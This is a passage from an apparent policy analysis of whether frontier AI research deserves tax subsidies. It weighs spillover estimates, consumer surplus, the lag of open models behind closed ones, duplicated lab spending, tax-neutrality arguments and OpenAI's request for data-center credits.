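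Outsiders would gain $4 from each extra dollar of research that a subsidy pays for if that dollar returned $5, the average for all research. It will return less if companies have already funded the most promising projects, or if extra researchers mostly duplicate existing work.

Jones and Summers give two reasons to think additional research won't yield much less than existing research. Companies rank projects by their own expected profit, so a project that is only marginal for the company may still be very valuable to others. It is also hard to tell in advance which projects will succeed. They cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm, where partners' initial scores for startups barely predicted eventual returns. If investors can't identify the best projects, those they turn down may be nearly as good as those they fund.

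They also calculate the next dollar's return with a standard growth model. The average return has to be multiplied by

*σ* / (1 + (*σ* − *θ*) × *g* / *r*)

Here *σ* is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas increases when research effort increases by 1 percent, and *θ* captures how much past discoveries help or hinder later ones. Nobody knows either value well, but given actual growth rates, choosing one determines the other. At one end of the range considered, past discoveries help a great deal (*θ* = 0.75) and extra effort adds little (*σ* = 0.23), so doubling research increases the flow of ideas by only 17 percent. The next dollar then yields 28 percent of the average. At the other end, it yields 86 percent.

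Applied to a ratio of 5, these factors give a total yield of $1.40 to $4.30 for the next dollar. Subtracting the company's own $1 leaves *b* between 0.4 and 3.3.

The width of this range matters for policy. In the earlier example of a 10 percent credit that raised a company's research by $8 million, a net benefit to outsiders of 40 cents per dollar left the country only $0.1 million ahead. With a net benefit of $3.30 per dollar, the country would gain about $23 million, or about $4 million if the credit raised research by only $2 million. At the top of the range, a credit can be worthwhile even if most of the money goes to research that companies would have done anyway.

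A *b* of 3.3 does not mean that the government should pay $3.30 for every dollar of research, because the formula *s* = *b* − *h* requires the value of *b* once the subsidy is in place, when companies are already doing more research and the best remaining projects are less valuable. How quickly *b* falls is uncertain, but suppose that outsiders always gain 3.3 times as much as the company, so that research returning $1 to the company yields $4.30 in total. Research is then worth continuing until the company's own return falls to about 23 cents per dollar spent, because at that point outsiders gain another 77 cents and the total benefit equals the cost. The ideal subsidy is therefore 77 cents per dollar. If the total yield were $1.40 instead of $4.30, the ideal subsidy would be 29 cents.

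Both figures exclude harms that national income doesn't measure and the cost of raising taxes. Even so, 29 cents is more than three times the US research credit's average effective rate of 8.2 percent.

### How well the estimates hold up

Jones and Summers probably credit research with too much of the growth in income. Workers get better at their jobs through practice, and some good ideas cost nothing to find. A Swedish ironworks at Horndal, for instance, grew more productive for years without apparent investment. Jones and Summers reply that practice usually improves a product or process that somebody first had to develop, and that most free ideas still take money to put into use. They add that returns would still be large even if half of all growth came without investment.

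That is true if one makes a single adjustment at a time. They also write that it is difficult to find an average return below $4 per $1, but combining their adjustments gives lower figures. If half of growth is free and all the investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost, the return is $2 per $1. If the discount rate is also 10 percent instead of 5, the return is $1, and research on average only breaks even. Combining all three assumptions seems too pessimistic, especially as they leave out the gains in health, but the $5 estimate is still less conservative than it sounds.

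The thought experiment also credits US research with growth that came from foreign discoveries. If American laboratories closed for a year, the country could still use new ideas from Germany or Japan, so it would lose less than a full year's growth. But the estimate also omits the benefits of American research to other countries. These errors partly offset each other for the world as a whole, but not for a government that cares mainly about its own citizens.

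Harm is a more serious omission. National income includes a polluting factory's output but mostly doesn't subtract the damage, and spending on the cleanup can add to the total. Jones and Summers raise their estimate to reflect longer lives, but they make no comparable deduction for damage that national income misses. Growth figures also can't include harm that hasn't happened yet. This may not change the conclusion for research in general. If *b* is 3.3, a subsidy would be a mistake only if uncounted harms exceeded $3 per dollar of research, which seems unlikely for the average project, but if *b* is 0.4, harms above 40 cents per dollar would be enough to make it one.

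The evidence suggests that research by large companies, which claim much of the money, spills over more than research by small firms, even though large companies can keep their discoveries secret and afford to defend their patents. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn. A Canadian study, *R&D Spillovers in Canadian Industry* (2019), found substantial spillovers but no support for Canada's policy of subsidizing small firms' research at a higher rate. The niche explanation suggests that a firm's size matters less than whether others can use its research, so a large company whose methods nobody else could use would also produce few spillovers.

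The case for supporting research as a whole is strong. Comparisons of companies, national growth figures and changes in government budgets have different weaknesses, but they all suggest that research is worth considerably more to society than to whoever pays for it. Without support, companies almost certainly do too little research, though how much too little is far less clear. The estimates are even less informative about any particular field. In Clancy's calculation, public research outside defense returns seven times as much as defense research, so the average of 71 percent is a poor estimate for either.

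## Whether the general estimates hold for frontier AI

A dollar spent on frontier AI might benefit outsiders far more than the average dollar of research does. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and build on, and scientists already use it to do other research. But it might also benefit outsiders less, because a handful of companies are spending enormous sums to develop similar systems at about the same time, and they publish less about their methods than they used to. Nobody has measured *b* directly for frontier AI, so all the evidence is partial. Harms are counted in *h*, not here.

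### What users gain beyond what they pay

Most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so sales are a poor guide to what the chatbots are worth to them. Economists instead try to measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a survey of 1,908 American users in March 2026. The survey asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average payment users would need, which was $124.50 a month. Users who give up a paid tool also save the subscription and presumably allow for that when answering, so the payment measures value over and above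 the price.

With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. Consumers worldwide paid about $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025, so American users alone seem to gain more than ten times what the companies take in from consumers. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate with a similar ratio, $97 billion of surplus against roughly $7 billion of US revenue in 2024.

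The distribution behind this average is very lopsided. Half of users would give up AI for a month for $11.40 or less. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, not $172 billion. At the other end, 12 percent refused even $500. The economists counted these people as if they would accept exactly $500, and they still account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The result therefore depends heavily on what a minority say they would do in a hypothetical situation. Their answers are plausible, though, because about the same share of respondents (not necessarily the same people) said that AI supports more than half of their work, and $500 a month may be too little for someone in that position.

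A bigger problem for setting a subsidy is that the survey measures how much people value having any AI tools at all. That value reflects all the research that ever went into the tools, while *b* is the benefit of the next dollar spent on research. A person who would want $500 to give up chatbots might need no payment to go back to last spring's version.

The change over time is more informative. Of the $56 billion increase between July 2025 and March 2026, about $31 billion came from existing users valuing the tools more, $20 billion from new users and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. Better models probably explain some of the $31 billion, but people may also have found more uses for tools they already had. Between March and July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models in April. One survey is thin evidence,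 and the fall may be noise, but ordinary users do not seem to gain much from each new release.

OpenAI alone spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Jones and Summers's cautious figure for research in general is that benefits are five times spending. Even if better models explained the whole $31 billion gain, it would have to last for years before American consumers' benefits reached five times what all the labs spent. Benefits to businesses and to consumers abroad would add to the total, perhaps a lot, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not try to measure them, or any effect of AI on the rate of scientific discovery.

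### How fast other developers catch up

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these closely follow the best closed models, the capabilities a closed lab develops soon become available to everyone for little more than the cost of computing.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by combining results on many tests into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

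Four months probably understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. The estimate rises to six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one, rather than be statistically hard to distinguish from it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are private, which suggests that some developers tune their models to the public tests. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, and an index of released models can't measure the lag behind unreleased ones. But even a ten-month lead is much shorter than the 20-year term of a patent.

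A short lag doesn't prove that knowledge has spilled over, since the followers could have made the same discoveries themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how they might avoid repeating the leaders' work. Researchers talk to one another and change jobs. Outsiders can reconstruct a method from scraps of public information, as when a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs had models of the same kind within months, some trained with several times less computing power. Part of the spillover in such cases may just be the news that something is possible.

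A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice loosely called distillation. Developers trained a small model on about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) of output from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The small model had less than a fifth as many active parameters as R1 but scored 93 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97 percent. On a graduate-level science test, it scored only 49 percent against R1's 72. Anthropic has accused MiniMax and two other Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude without permission, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output.

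Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold, and thinks copied methods help less. That seems right, because MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so they can't simply be copying the leaders' results. Some discoveries also help more at larger scale, which makes them less useful to a lab with fewer chips. The leaders copy too, especially from developers that publish their models.

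Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models overall have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Much of the gain to rival developers therefore goes abroad, and a government that counts only domestic benefits would exclude it. American users and businesses still get some benefit because they can download the open-weight models.

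### Mathematics given away

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI companies benefiting others. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

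In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once, 63 percent of them full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result still cost only about $1,000 to $11,000. Because nobody can patent a theorem or charge for using it, OpenAI gets publicity from these results and outsiders get all the other benefits.

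The value of these gifts is much harder to estimate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects some uses to emerge once mathematicians understand and start to apply the new ideas, as usually happens in mathematics. This has begun on a small scale. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that an earlier AI result, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, has already prompted further work. But economic benefits from pure mathematics can take decades, and a 20-year delay cuts Jones and Summers's baseline return by more than half.

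OpenAI also released the theorems but disclosed little about how it got them, including the prompts for only ten of the 372. Such a release helps mathematicians a great deal but offers rival AI developers rather little.

In other sciences the evidence is weaker. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) compares about 1.1 million publications, measuring novelty by unusual combinations of earlier ideas. Almost 22 percent of the publications using AI rank among the most novel tenth, against under 10 percent of the rest. Those using AI are also cited more. However, ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and papers that used it only as a tool were the least likely to introduce a new term. AI very likely makes some difference to science, but this comparison can't show how much.

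### Labs publish less than they did

Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. A lab that made a comparable discovery today might well keep it secret. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their largest models. Companies now produce over 90 percent of notable models, so academics can't fill much of the gap. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a similar finding for the industry as a whole. The top AI startups barely publish their research, according to a *Science* article quoted by Roughly Daily.

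Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on a mathematical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. A developer sells access to a business, which has to adapt the AI model to its own product. The developer can make this easier by sharing tools and technical information, which increases sales now. But the business can reuse some of what it learns to adopt a competitor's model later. Once keeping the customer becomes valuable enough, the developer holds information back. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026.

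In their model, a subsidy that pays part of what businesses spend on using AI can make things worse, because the developer may raise its price by more than the subsidy and become less open. In other circumstances, a small subsidy benefits everyone. The result doesn't carry over directly to the research credit, since the subsidy is for using AI rather than for research. But it suggests that *b* depends partly on developers' choices and could change in response to policy.

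So far, secrecy seems to have slowed imitation only a little. As disclosure fell, the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier grew from three months to four. Competitors may be getting most of the useful knowledge from staff who change companies and from model outputs. They may also be repeating unpublished experiments, in which case they catch up just as fast but society pays for the same knowledge several times.

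### Five labs and one result

Frontier labs appear to be repeating some of each other's work. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI announced new results on open problems in September 2026, Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in AI mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Much of the spending behind these results went toward the same general abilities, although the labs may have used different methods and different theorems are not duplicates.

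Economists analyze this kind of competition as a patent race, in which several companies compete for one prize. Suppose *n* companies each spend *c* for an equal chance at a prize worth *V*. Each expects to receive *V* / *n*, so companies keep entering as long as that exceeds *c*. When entry stops, *V* / *n* = *c*, and the companies have together spent *nc* = *V*, the entire value of the prize, to produce one invention. Because each company considers its own chance of winning but ignores how its entry lowers the others' chances, competition for one prize can produce too much research even when each company behaves sensibly.

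Several AI labs usually share a market instead of one lab taking all of it, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a new capability is worth $100 billion to society in today's money, with $60 billion going to the labs that develop it as profit before research costs and $40 billion going to everyone else. Five labs each spend $10 billion on it and all succeed at the same time. Each earns $12 billion, so each comes out $2 billion ahead. Society has spent $50 billion and received $100 billion, which looks like a good return of two to one.

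If the fifth lab had stayed out, society would have had the same capability for $40 billion. The social return on the fifth lab's spending is therefore zero, and its $10 billion is lost. The $12 billion it earns comes entirely from the other four labs, whose shares fall from $15 billion each to $12 billion. In the terms of the economic test, *p* is 1.2 and *b* is minus 1.2. A subsidy would encourage this wasted spending, even though the average return of two to one would appear to justify it.

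The result depends on how certain success is. Suppose each lab has the same chance of succeeding, independently of the others, and those that succeed share the $60 billion:

| Each lab's chance of success | The fifth lab's expected earnings | What its attempt adds for society |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.0 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $11.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | $8.1 billion | $8.2 billion |

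When each lab will probably fail, a fifth attempt is quite likely to matter. The table somewhat overstates this likelihood, because labs that use similar methods tend to fail together. Scaling up a known method is closer to the first row and trying a new idea is closer to the last, but the research credit applies at the same rate to both.

Even if all five labs were certain to succeed, the fifth could still make the capability arrive sooner. At a discount rate of 5 percent, having a $100 billion capability a month earlier is worth about $0.4 billion, so the fifth lab would have to save about two years to justify its $10 billion cost. That seems unlikely when the leaders finish within months of one another, unless an extra rival makes them all work faster, which is also what people worried about an AI race fear. Another competitor also tends to lower prices. Most of that effect only moves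 money from labs to customers, but if lower prices lead more people to use AI, the extra use is a real gain. This gain is probably large when a second lab enters a market that had only one, but much smaller when a fifth lab joins four others.

Late entrants can also innovate rather than copy. DeepSeek started with far less computing power than the leaders, and it developed and published methods that save a lot of computing.

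Supporters of a general subsidy can reasonably reply that every industry duplicates some research, and that Jones and Summers's estimates already include the cost of it. Duplication therefore lowers *b* for frontier AI relative to other research only if AI labs duplicate more than, say, drug companies do. They may well do so, because there are so few of them, their products are so similar and they keep so much secret, but nobody has compared the two.

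### How much knowledge a dollar of computing buys

The cost of computing is a separate reason to doubt that the general estimates hold for frontier AI. Other people can reuse what a lab learns from an experiment, but not the chip time it used. If the price of chip time doubles, the same discovery costs nearly twice as much, so *b* per dollar falls by almost half.

Spending on frontier AI has grown so fast that diminishing returns could matter a great deal. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a lab triples its spending every year and its models improve at a steady pace, each dollar buys a third as much improvement as it did the year before. But each improvement may be worth more than the last. Going from a model that assists a scientist to one that can work alone might be worth more than all the earlier improvements combined.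 So it isn't clear that returns per dollar are falling, but the value of each improvement has to rise very quickly to prevent it.

Better methods can sometimes replace computing power. OLMo 3.1 Think, a fairly small open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests thanks to careful selection of its training data, even though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Anyone can adopt such a technique, but a credit proportional to spending gives more money to developers who spend more to get the same result.

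### Imitation also weakens the incentive to invest

Fast imitation raises *b* but lowers *p*, because a lab has less time to earn back what it spent. Suppose a lab can develop a new model for $10 billion and earn $1 billion a month until somebody offers a cheap equivalent. It would build the model if it expected a 12-month lead, which would bring in $12 billion, but not if it expected a six-month lead, which would bring in only $6 billion, even though the public would have gone on benefiting for years. This is the classic reason to subsidize research, and it may apply unusually well to AI. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and promised to give away the weights. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes such models as spreading rapidly.

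The same imitation also eases the patent-race problem, because if rivals copy a result within months, the prize for reaching it first is smaller and fewer labs will spend $10 billion chasing it. Frontier AI shows signs of both a short lead, which could mean too little research, and a large prize, which could mean too much. Labs' budgets have kept growing while open-weight models stayed a few months behind, which suggests that the leaders still expect a very large prize. Underinvestment is therefore less likely than overinvestment at the moment, though still possible for the research that is easiest to copy.

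A lab can also protect its lead by telling outsiders less or by keeping its best model for its own use. Either would raise *p* and lower *b*. A subsidy doesn't prevent this, since the lab receives the same money whether or not anyone else learns from its work.

### Measurements that would help

The past benefits of frontier AI per dollar are probably at least as large as those of other research, given how much users gain and how quickly knowledge spreads. The benefits of the next dollar are less certain. *b* could be near zero or negative for a well-funded lab repeating what several others are doing, and above the 0.4 to 3.3 range for research in general if the dollar produces a new method that everyone soon copies. The uncertainty about frontier AI is therefore wider than the uncertainty about research as a whole, and calculating a single average for the field would not be much use.

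Bloom and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to frontier AI. It relies on patents, which reveal little about a field that depends on secrets, and on the accounts of listed companies. OpenAI is not listed yet, and Google and Meta report their AI research spending together with all their other research.

Some of the missing figures should be fairly easy to get. Surveys could ask people and businesses how much payment they would want for using only year-old models for a month. Their answers would be much closer to the value of recent research than the payment they would want for giving up AI entirely. It would be harder to find out how much a follower saves thanks to the leaders, because few companies have detailed public accounts, and those are mostly followers. Measuring how much research the leading labs duplicate would require comparing their experiments, including the failed ones,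 which the labs have strong commercial reasons to keep secret.

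## The case for treating AI like any other research

Nobody can measure *b* for frontier AI with much confidence, so some tax experts would rather not base policy on it. They want tax law to be neutral, treating investments the same way whatever technology they involve, so that companies choose projects on their merits and not for their tax treatment. People can hold this view even if they think AI is overrated.

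In 2026 the argument came up mostly in response to bills about data centers. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers. Wyden proposed the same in August, along with a new tax on data center operators' sales. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors broad taxes with few exceptions, replied in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026).

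### Drawing lines around a technology

Warner's bill counts a facility as an AI data center if at least 20 percent of its use is for AI, but Lautz and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't explain how to measure that share. The bill also exempts buildings with a high environmental rating. Wyden would exempt "internet infrastructure" from the sales tax without defining the term. Lautz and colleagues conclude that such rules would complicate the tax code and draw arbitrary lines between similar investments.

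Exceptions also give companies something to lobby for. David Schweikert, who chairs Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argues in the committee's *Putting Innovation at the Center of Pro-Growth Tax Policy* (2026) that narrow tax breaks tend to favor established companies over newcomers, and that governments have often turned sound ideas into handouts for unproductive firms. He would rather remove most such breaks and lower the tax rate for everyone.

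Both objections rest on a doubt that officials can tell good research from bad. If partners at a prominent venture capital firm could barely predict which startups would succeed, tax officials are unlikely to do better. But a special rule for AI only requires officials to judge whether the field as a whole is unusual, which is easier than picking projects within it.

Suppose the average research project warrants a subsidy of 30 cents per dollar, and every company gets that rate. If AI warrants only 20 cents, the general rate is 10 cents too high. Officials who set a separate rate for AI but typically miss by 20 cents would make things worse. If AI instead warrants a tax of 10 cents, the general rate is 40 cents too high, and the same officials would improve on it. The waste grows roughly with the square of the error, because a larger error changes more research and each change does more damage.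 Missing by 40 cents therefore wastes about four times as much as missing by 20. The case for giving AI the general rate is strong if AI resembles other research or if officials are very bad at measuring the difference.

A general credit also requires decisions about what qualifies, and it also attracts lobbying. The disputes over Meta's "pilot models" and OpenAI's request about rented computers are both about what counts as research spending, and they arose without a special rule for AI.

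### Whether existing taxes will collect AI's gains

Lautz and colleagues also argue that the government doesn't need a special tax to share in AI's success. They expect existing taxes on corporate income, capital gains and property to raise revenue from unusually large profits, and wage taxes to bring in more if the gains spread through the economy.

Expensing fits this argument well because it makes the government something like a 21 percent partner in each project. If a lab spends $100 and gets back $300 a year later, the government gives up $21 in tax at the start and collects $63 at the end. The $21 would have grown to $23.10 at a normal return of 10 percent, so the government comes out $39.90 ahead. That is 21 percent of the $190 the project earned beyond a normal return. Denying expensing would mostly bring tax payments forward, while discouraging some investment.

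In practice the government collects less than this. In 2025, 706 large American corporations paid federal income tax equal to 10.4 percent of their US profits, according to ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less* (2026). Some of the shortfall is temporary, since companies that deduct equipment today can't deduct it again later. But while investment keeps growing, new deductions can more than replace the ones already used. Faler's *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (2026) names AI spending as a big reason corporate tax payments are falling while profits soar. Shareholders also owe no capital gains tax until they sell, and the benefits users get from free chatbots aren't taxed.

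So existing taxes will collect part of AI's gains, though probably well below 21 percent for some years. This is still a fair argument against a special AI tax, but it doesn't support the research credit. With the $10 credit from the earlier example, the government covers $28.90 of a $100 project but collects only 21 percent of the proceeds.

### Neutrality and the research credit

Under a strictly neutral tax code, AI companies could deduct their investments immediately, but no company would receive a research credit. Occhino (2025), in *Investment Expensing Without Tax Credits or Interest Deductibility*, finds that equal tax rates across investments require immediate deductions, no investment credits, and no deduction for interest. The US tax code is far from this, and the Congressional Research Service says the code favors research more than any other investment.

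Most defenders of neutrality don't go that far. Schweikert accepts a research credit because innovators can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries, though he sets "a very high bar" for any exception. He also thinks research matters more for growth than other investment. He compares two models of letting companies expense research. In the Tax Foundation's model, expensing eventually raises national income by 0.13 percent. In a model where new firms keep displacing old ones, the gain reaches 0.55 percent after 50 years and keeps growing. The comparison is more an illustration than evidence, because he set the second model to match the first in year 10, and the second model assumes that research permanently affects the growth rate.

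Lautz and colleagues appeal to spillovers too. They note that economists often use them to justify favorable treatment of research, and contrast this with proposals to tax AI more. The point is reasonable, but anyone who supports the credit because research benefits outsiders also has to consider harms to outsiders.

A more modest principle is that all research should get the same credit. The law professor Andrew Leahey relied on it when he backed OpenAI's request about rented computers, and warned in Bloomberg Tax against making AI a "second-class citizen". The principle works well against accidental exclusions, such as those caused by a rule written for mainframes. It is less helpful against a proposal to exclude AI deliberately because of its effects, since the dispute is then about whether AI is like other research.

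Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute also wants government to stop favoring particular industries, so in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is* (2026) he calls for "nixing all the subsidies" that states and localities give data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption alone cost more than $1 billion in 2024. Lincicome expects companies to build the data centers anyway, and thinks they play states against each other to get better deals. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes the phrase without the words about states and localities, which makes it sound like a call to end federal support too. Lincicome's reasoning would count against the federal credit only if the credit also pays for research that companies would do regardless.

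### When an activity has unusual harms

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu asks readers to imagine a late 19th-century tax designed to slow down railroads. The comparison is effective against worries that apply to any major technology, such as the loss of particular jobs, but less so against concerns about harms specific to AI. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel distinguish between these two sets of public concerns in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*.

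If AI's harms are unusually large, the general subsidy rate is wrong for it, but defenders of neutrality can answer that governments should deal with the harms themselves. Lincicome, for example, calls some AI safety concerns alarming but wants policymakers to address them directly instead of restricting data centers.

Addressing the harm directly is usually better than taking away the tax credit. If developers had to pay for the damage they cause, they would have a reason to run safer experiments, and careful labs would keep their subsidy. Taking the credit away from every lab gives none of them that reason. But this argument holds only if the direct measures work. If they don't, subsidizing research that harms outsiders more than it helps them makes things worse, even if some other law ought to deal with the harm.

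### What counts as neutral

Defenders of equal treatment often take present law as a neutral starting point. *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disputes this, arguing that the code subsidizes corporate borrowing for AI data centers, encourages companies to finance them with debt and adds to financial risk.

The subsidy comes from combining expensing with the deduction for interest. Suppose the $100 in the earlier expensing example buys chips, and the company borrows the $79 they cost after the deduction at 10 percent. A year later it owes $86.90. If the chips bring in $110, they leave exactly that much after tax, so the company breaks even before deducting any interest. Deducting the $7.90 of interest saves it another $1.66, so it would break even if the chips brought in only $107.90. An investment that earns 7.9 percent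 before tax can therefore pay for a loan at 10 percent. The lender may owe tax on the interest, which reduces the overall subsidy, but some lenders, such as pension funds, owe little or none.

*What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)* (Pomerleau 2026) responds to Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel's estimate that investment in computer equipment faces an effective tax rate of minus 46 percent. On the usual definition, such a rate means that an investment earning about 6.8 percent before tax gives investors 10 percent after tax, not that the government pays 46 percent of the price of the equipment.

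Any company that borrows to buy equipment gets the same tax treatment as an AI company. But companies building AI data centers buy so much equipment that they can benefit far more than a business that mostly employs people. A neutral reform would end the advantage for everyone. A proposal by Gale, Looney and Patel, published by The Hamilton Project (2026), would let companies expense all investment but end the interest deduction, bringing the corporate tax rate on new investment to zero. AI companies would lose some support without any special rule against them.

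Others think zero is the wrong standard. *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense* (Batchelder 2026) argues that expensing favors capital over labor because it exempts normal profits on investment from tax. In reply to similar claims, Muresianu notes that companies can also deduct wages in full. Both are right about part of the system. A company deducts $100 of wages and $100 of chips in the same way, but the worker then pays income and payroll tax on the wages. Counting such taxes, *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center 2026) puts the effective tax at 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment.

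Neutrality between kinds of equipment therefore supports expensing for AI chips, but neutrality between people and machines may not. Neither justifies the extra advantage from debt, so defenders of neutrality can't oppose a change just because it costs AI companies money.

### OpenAI's case from national rivalry

People often combine the argument for neutrality with one about national rivalry, but the two fit together poorly because the rivalry argument relies on AI being special. Lautz and colleagues warn that data center taxes could push AI investment abroad and erode an American advantage. Lincicome adds that jobs, tax base and geopolitical influence would leave with the investment.

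OpenAI made the fullest version of the case in its October 27, 2025 letter to the White House. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that American leadership ensures that AI will benefit as many people as possible. China added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, a gap that Lehane warned threatened this lead. He asked the government to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, AI server production, and grid parts such as transformers. He also asked for grants and loans to counter China where it distorts markets for materials such as copper and rare earths.

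Granting the request would be expensive. OpenAI expected investment in the data center sites it had already announced to exceed $400 billion within three years. If half of that qualified at the chip credit's 35 percent rate, the cost would be about $70 billion, more than a third of the five-year cost of the research credit for all companies. Much of the money would go to sites that OpenAI had already chosen without the credit.

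Leahey, who later supported OpenAI on rented computers, strongly opposed this request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) because the credit would come on top of state and local tax breaks and pay for infrastructure that mainly serves the company. He would accept support only with enforceable conditions, such as repayment if promised jobs don't appear. His positions are consistent because the request on rented computers was for equal access to an existing credit, while this one was for a new subsidy. Warren, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), worried that taxpayers would bear the risk while investors kept the profits. She noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

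Lehane's own evidence is also weak support for the request. If electricity is the bottleneck, a credit for data centers increases demand for electricity when it is already in short supply. Support for transformers and faster permits for power lines, which Lehane also wanted, would address the shortage more directly. The credit would also increase demand for skilled labor. OpenAI estimates that its plans for the next five years require about 20 percent of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialized electricians. This is an opportunity for workers, as Lehane says, but other builders will need those electricians too.

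### A lead, or matching subsidies

A subsidy helps a country stay ahead only if its rivals don't respond in kind. Suppose either of two countries can spend $10 billion on a subsidy that draws investment worth $25 billion away from the other. A country that subsidizes alone gains $15 billion, and its rival loses $25 billion. If both subsidize, no investment moves and each loses $10 billion. Each country is $15 billion better off subsidizing whatever the other does, so both subsidize and end up worse off than if neither had.

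American states seem to be in roughly this position. Several tried to end their data center subsidies in 2026, but only Maine repealed all of its own, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers*.

US tax law already gives companies a strong reason to do their research at home. At a 10 percent discount rate, deducting $100 of domestic research is worth $21, while deducting $100 of foreign research is worth about $11.20 because it must be written off over 15 years. The research credit widens the gap by another $7.90. IBJ's *Tech industry warns investment pledges hinge on research tax break* reports that, before Congress restored the domestic deduction, technology companies warned they might pull back from pledges of US investment without it. Such warnings are weak evidence, since even companies that would stay anyway have an incentive to make them. The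 Tax Foundation finds that foreign research generally complements domestic research instead of replacing it, so penalizing foreign research may also backfire.

Rivalry with China differs from competition between U.S. states because American labs are unlikely to move there. China would respond by funding its own developers, so subsidies in both countries would increase total AI research. That could be good for the world if the extra research brings outsiders more benefit than harm, but if it does more harm, both governments would be paying to increase that harm.

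The United States leads China in research spending as a share of national income, at about 3.4 percent in 2023 compared with 2.58 percent, but China's spending grew by 8.7 percent that year and America's by only 1.7 percent. These totals from the Congressional Research Service don't separate AI from other research, and they measure how much research each country does rather than how generously it subsidizes that research.

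More American research doesn't necessarily lengthen the American lead. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, partly by learning from American models. If a subsidy speeds up the leaders and the followers copy them just as quickly, both advance faster and the gap stays the same. A subsidy could still widen the gap if it paid for something followers can't easily copy, such as computing capacity, but the research credit isn't targeted that way.

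## The case against: harms that developers do not bear

Critics of the subsidy think *h*, the harm to outsiders that developers don't pay for, is unusually large for frontier AI. They worry most about catastrophes that have never happened, so economists can't estimate *h* from company data, which is how they estimated spillovers. Their estimates of *h* rest on assumptions instead, and vary widely.

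### Why a company undercounts harm

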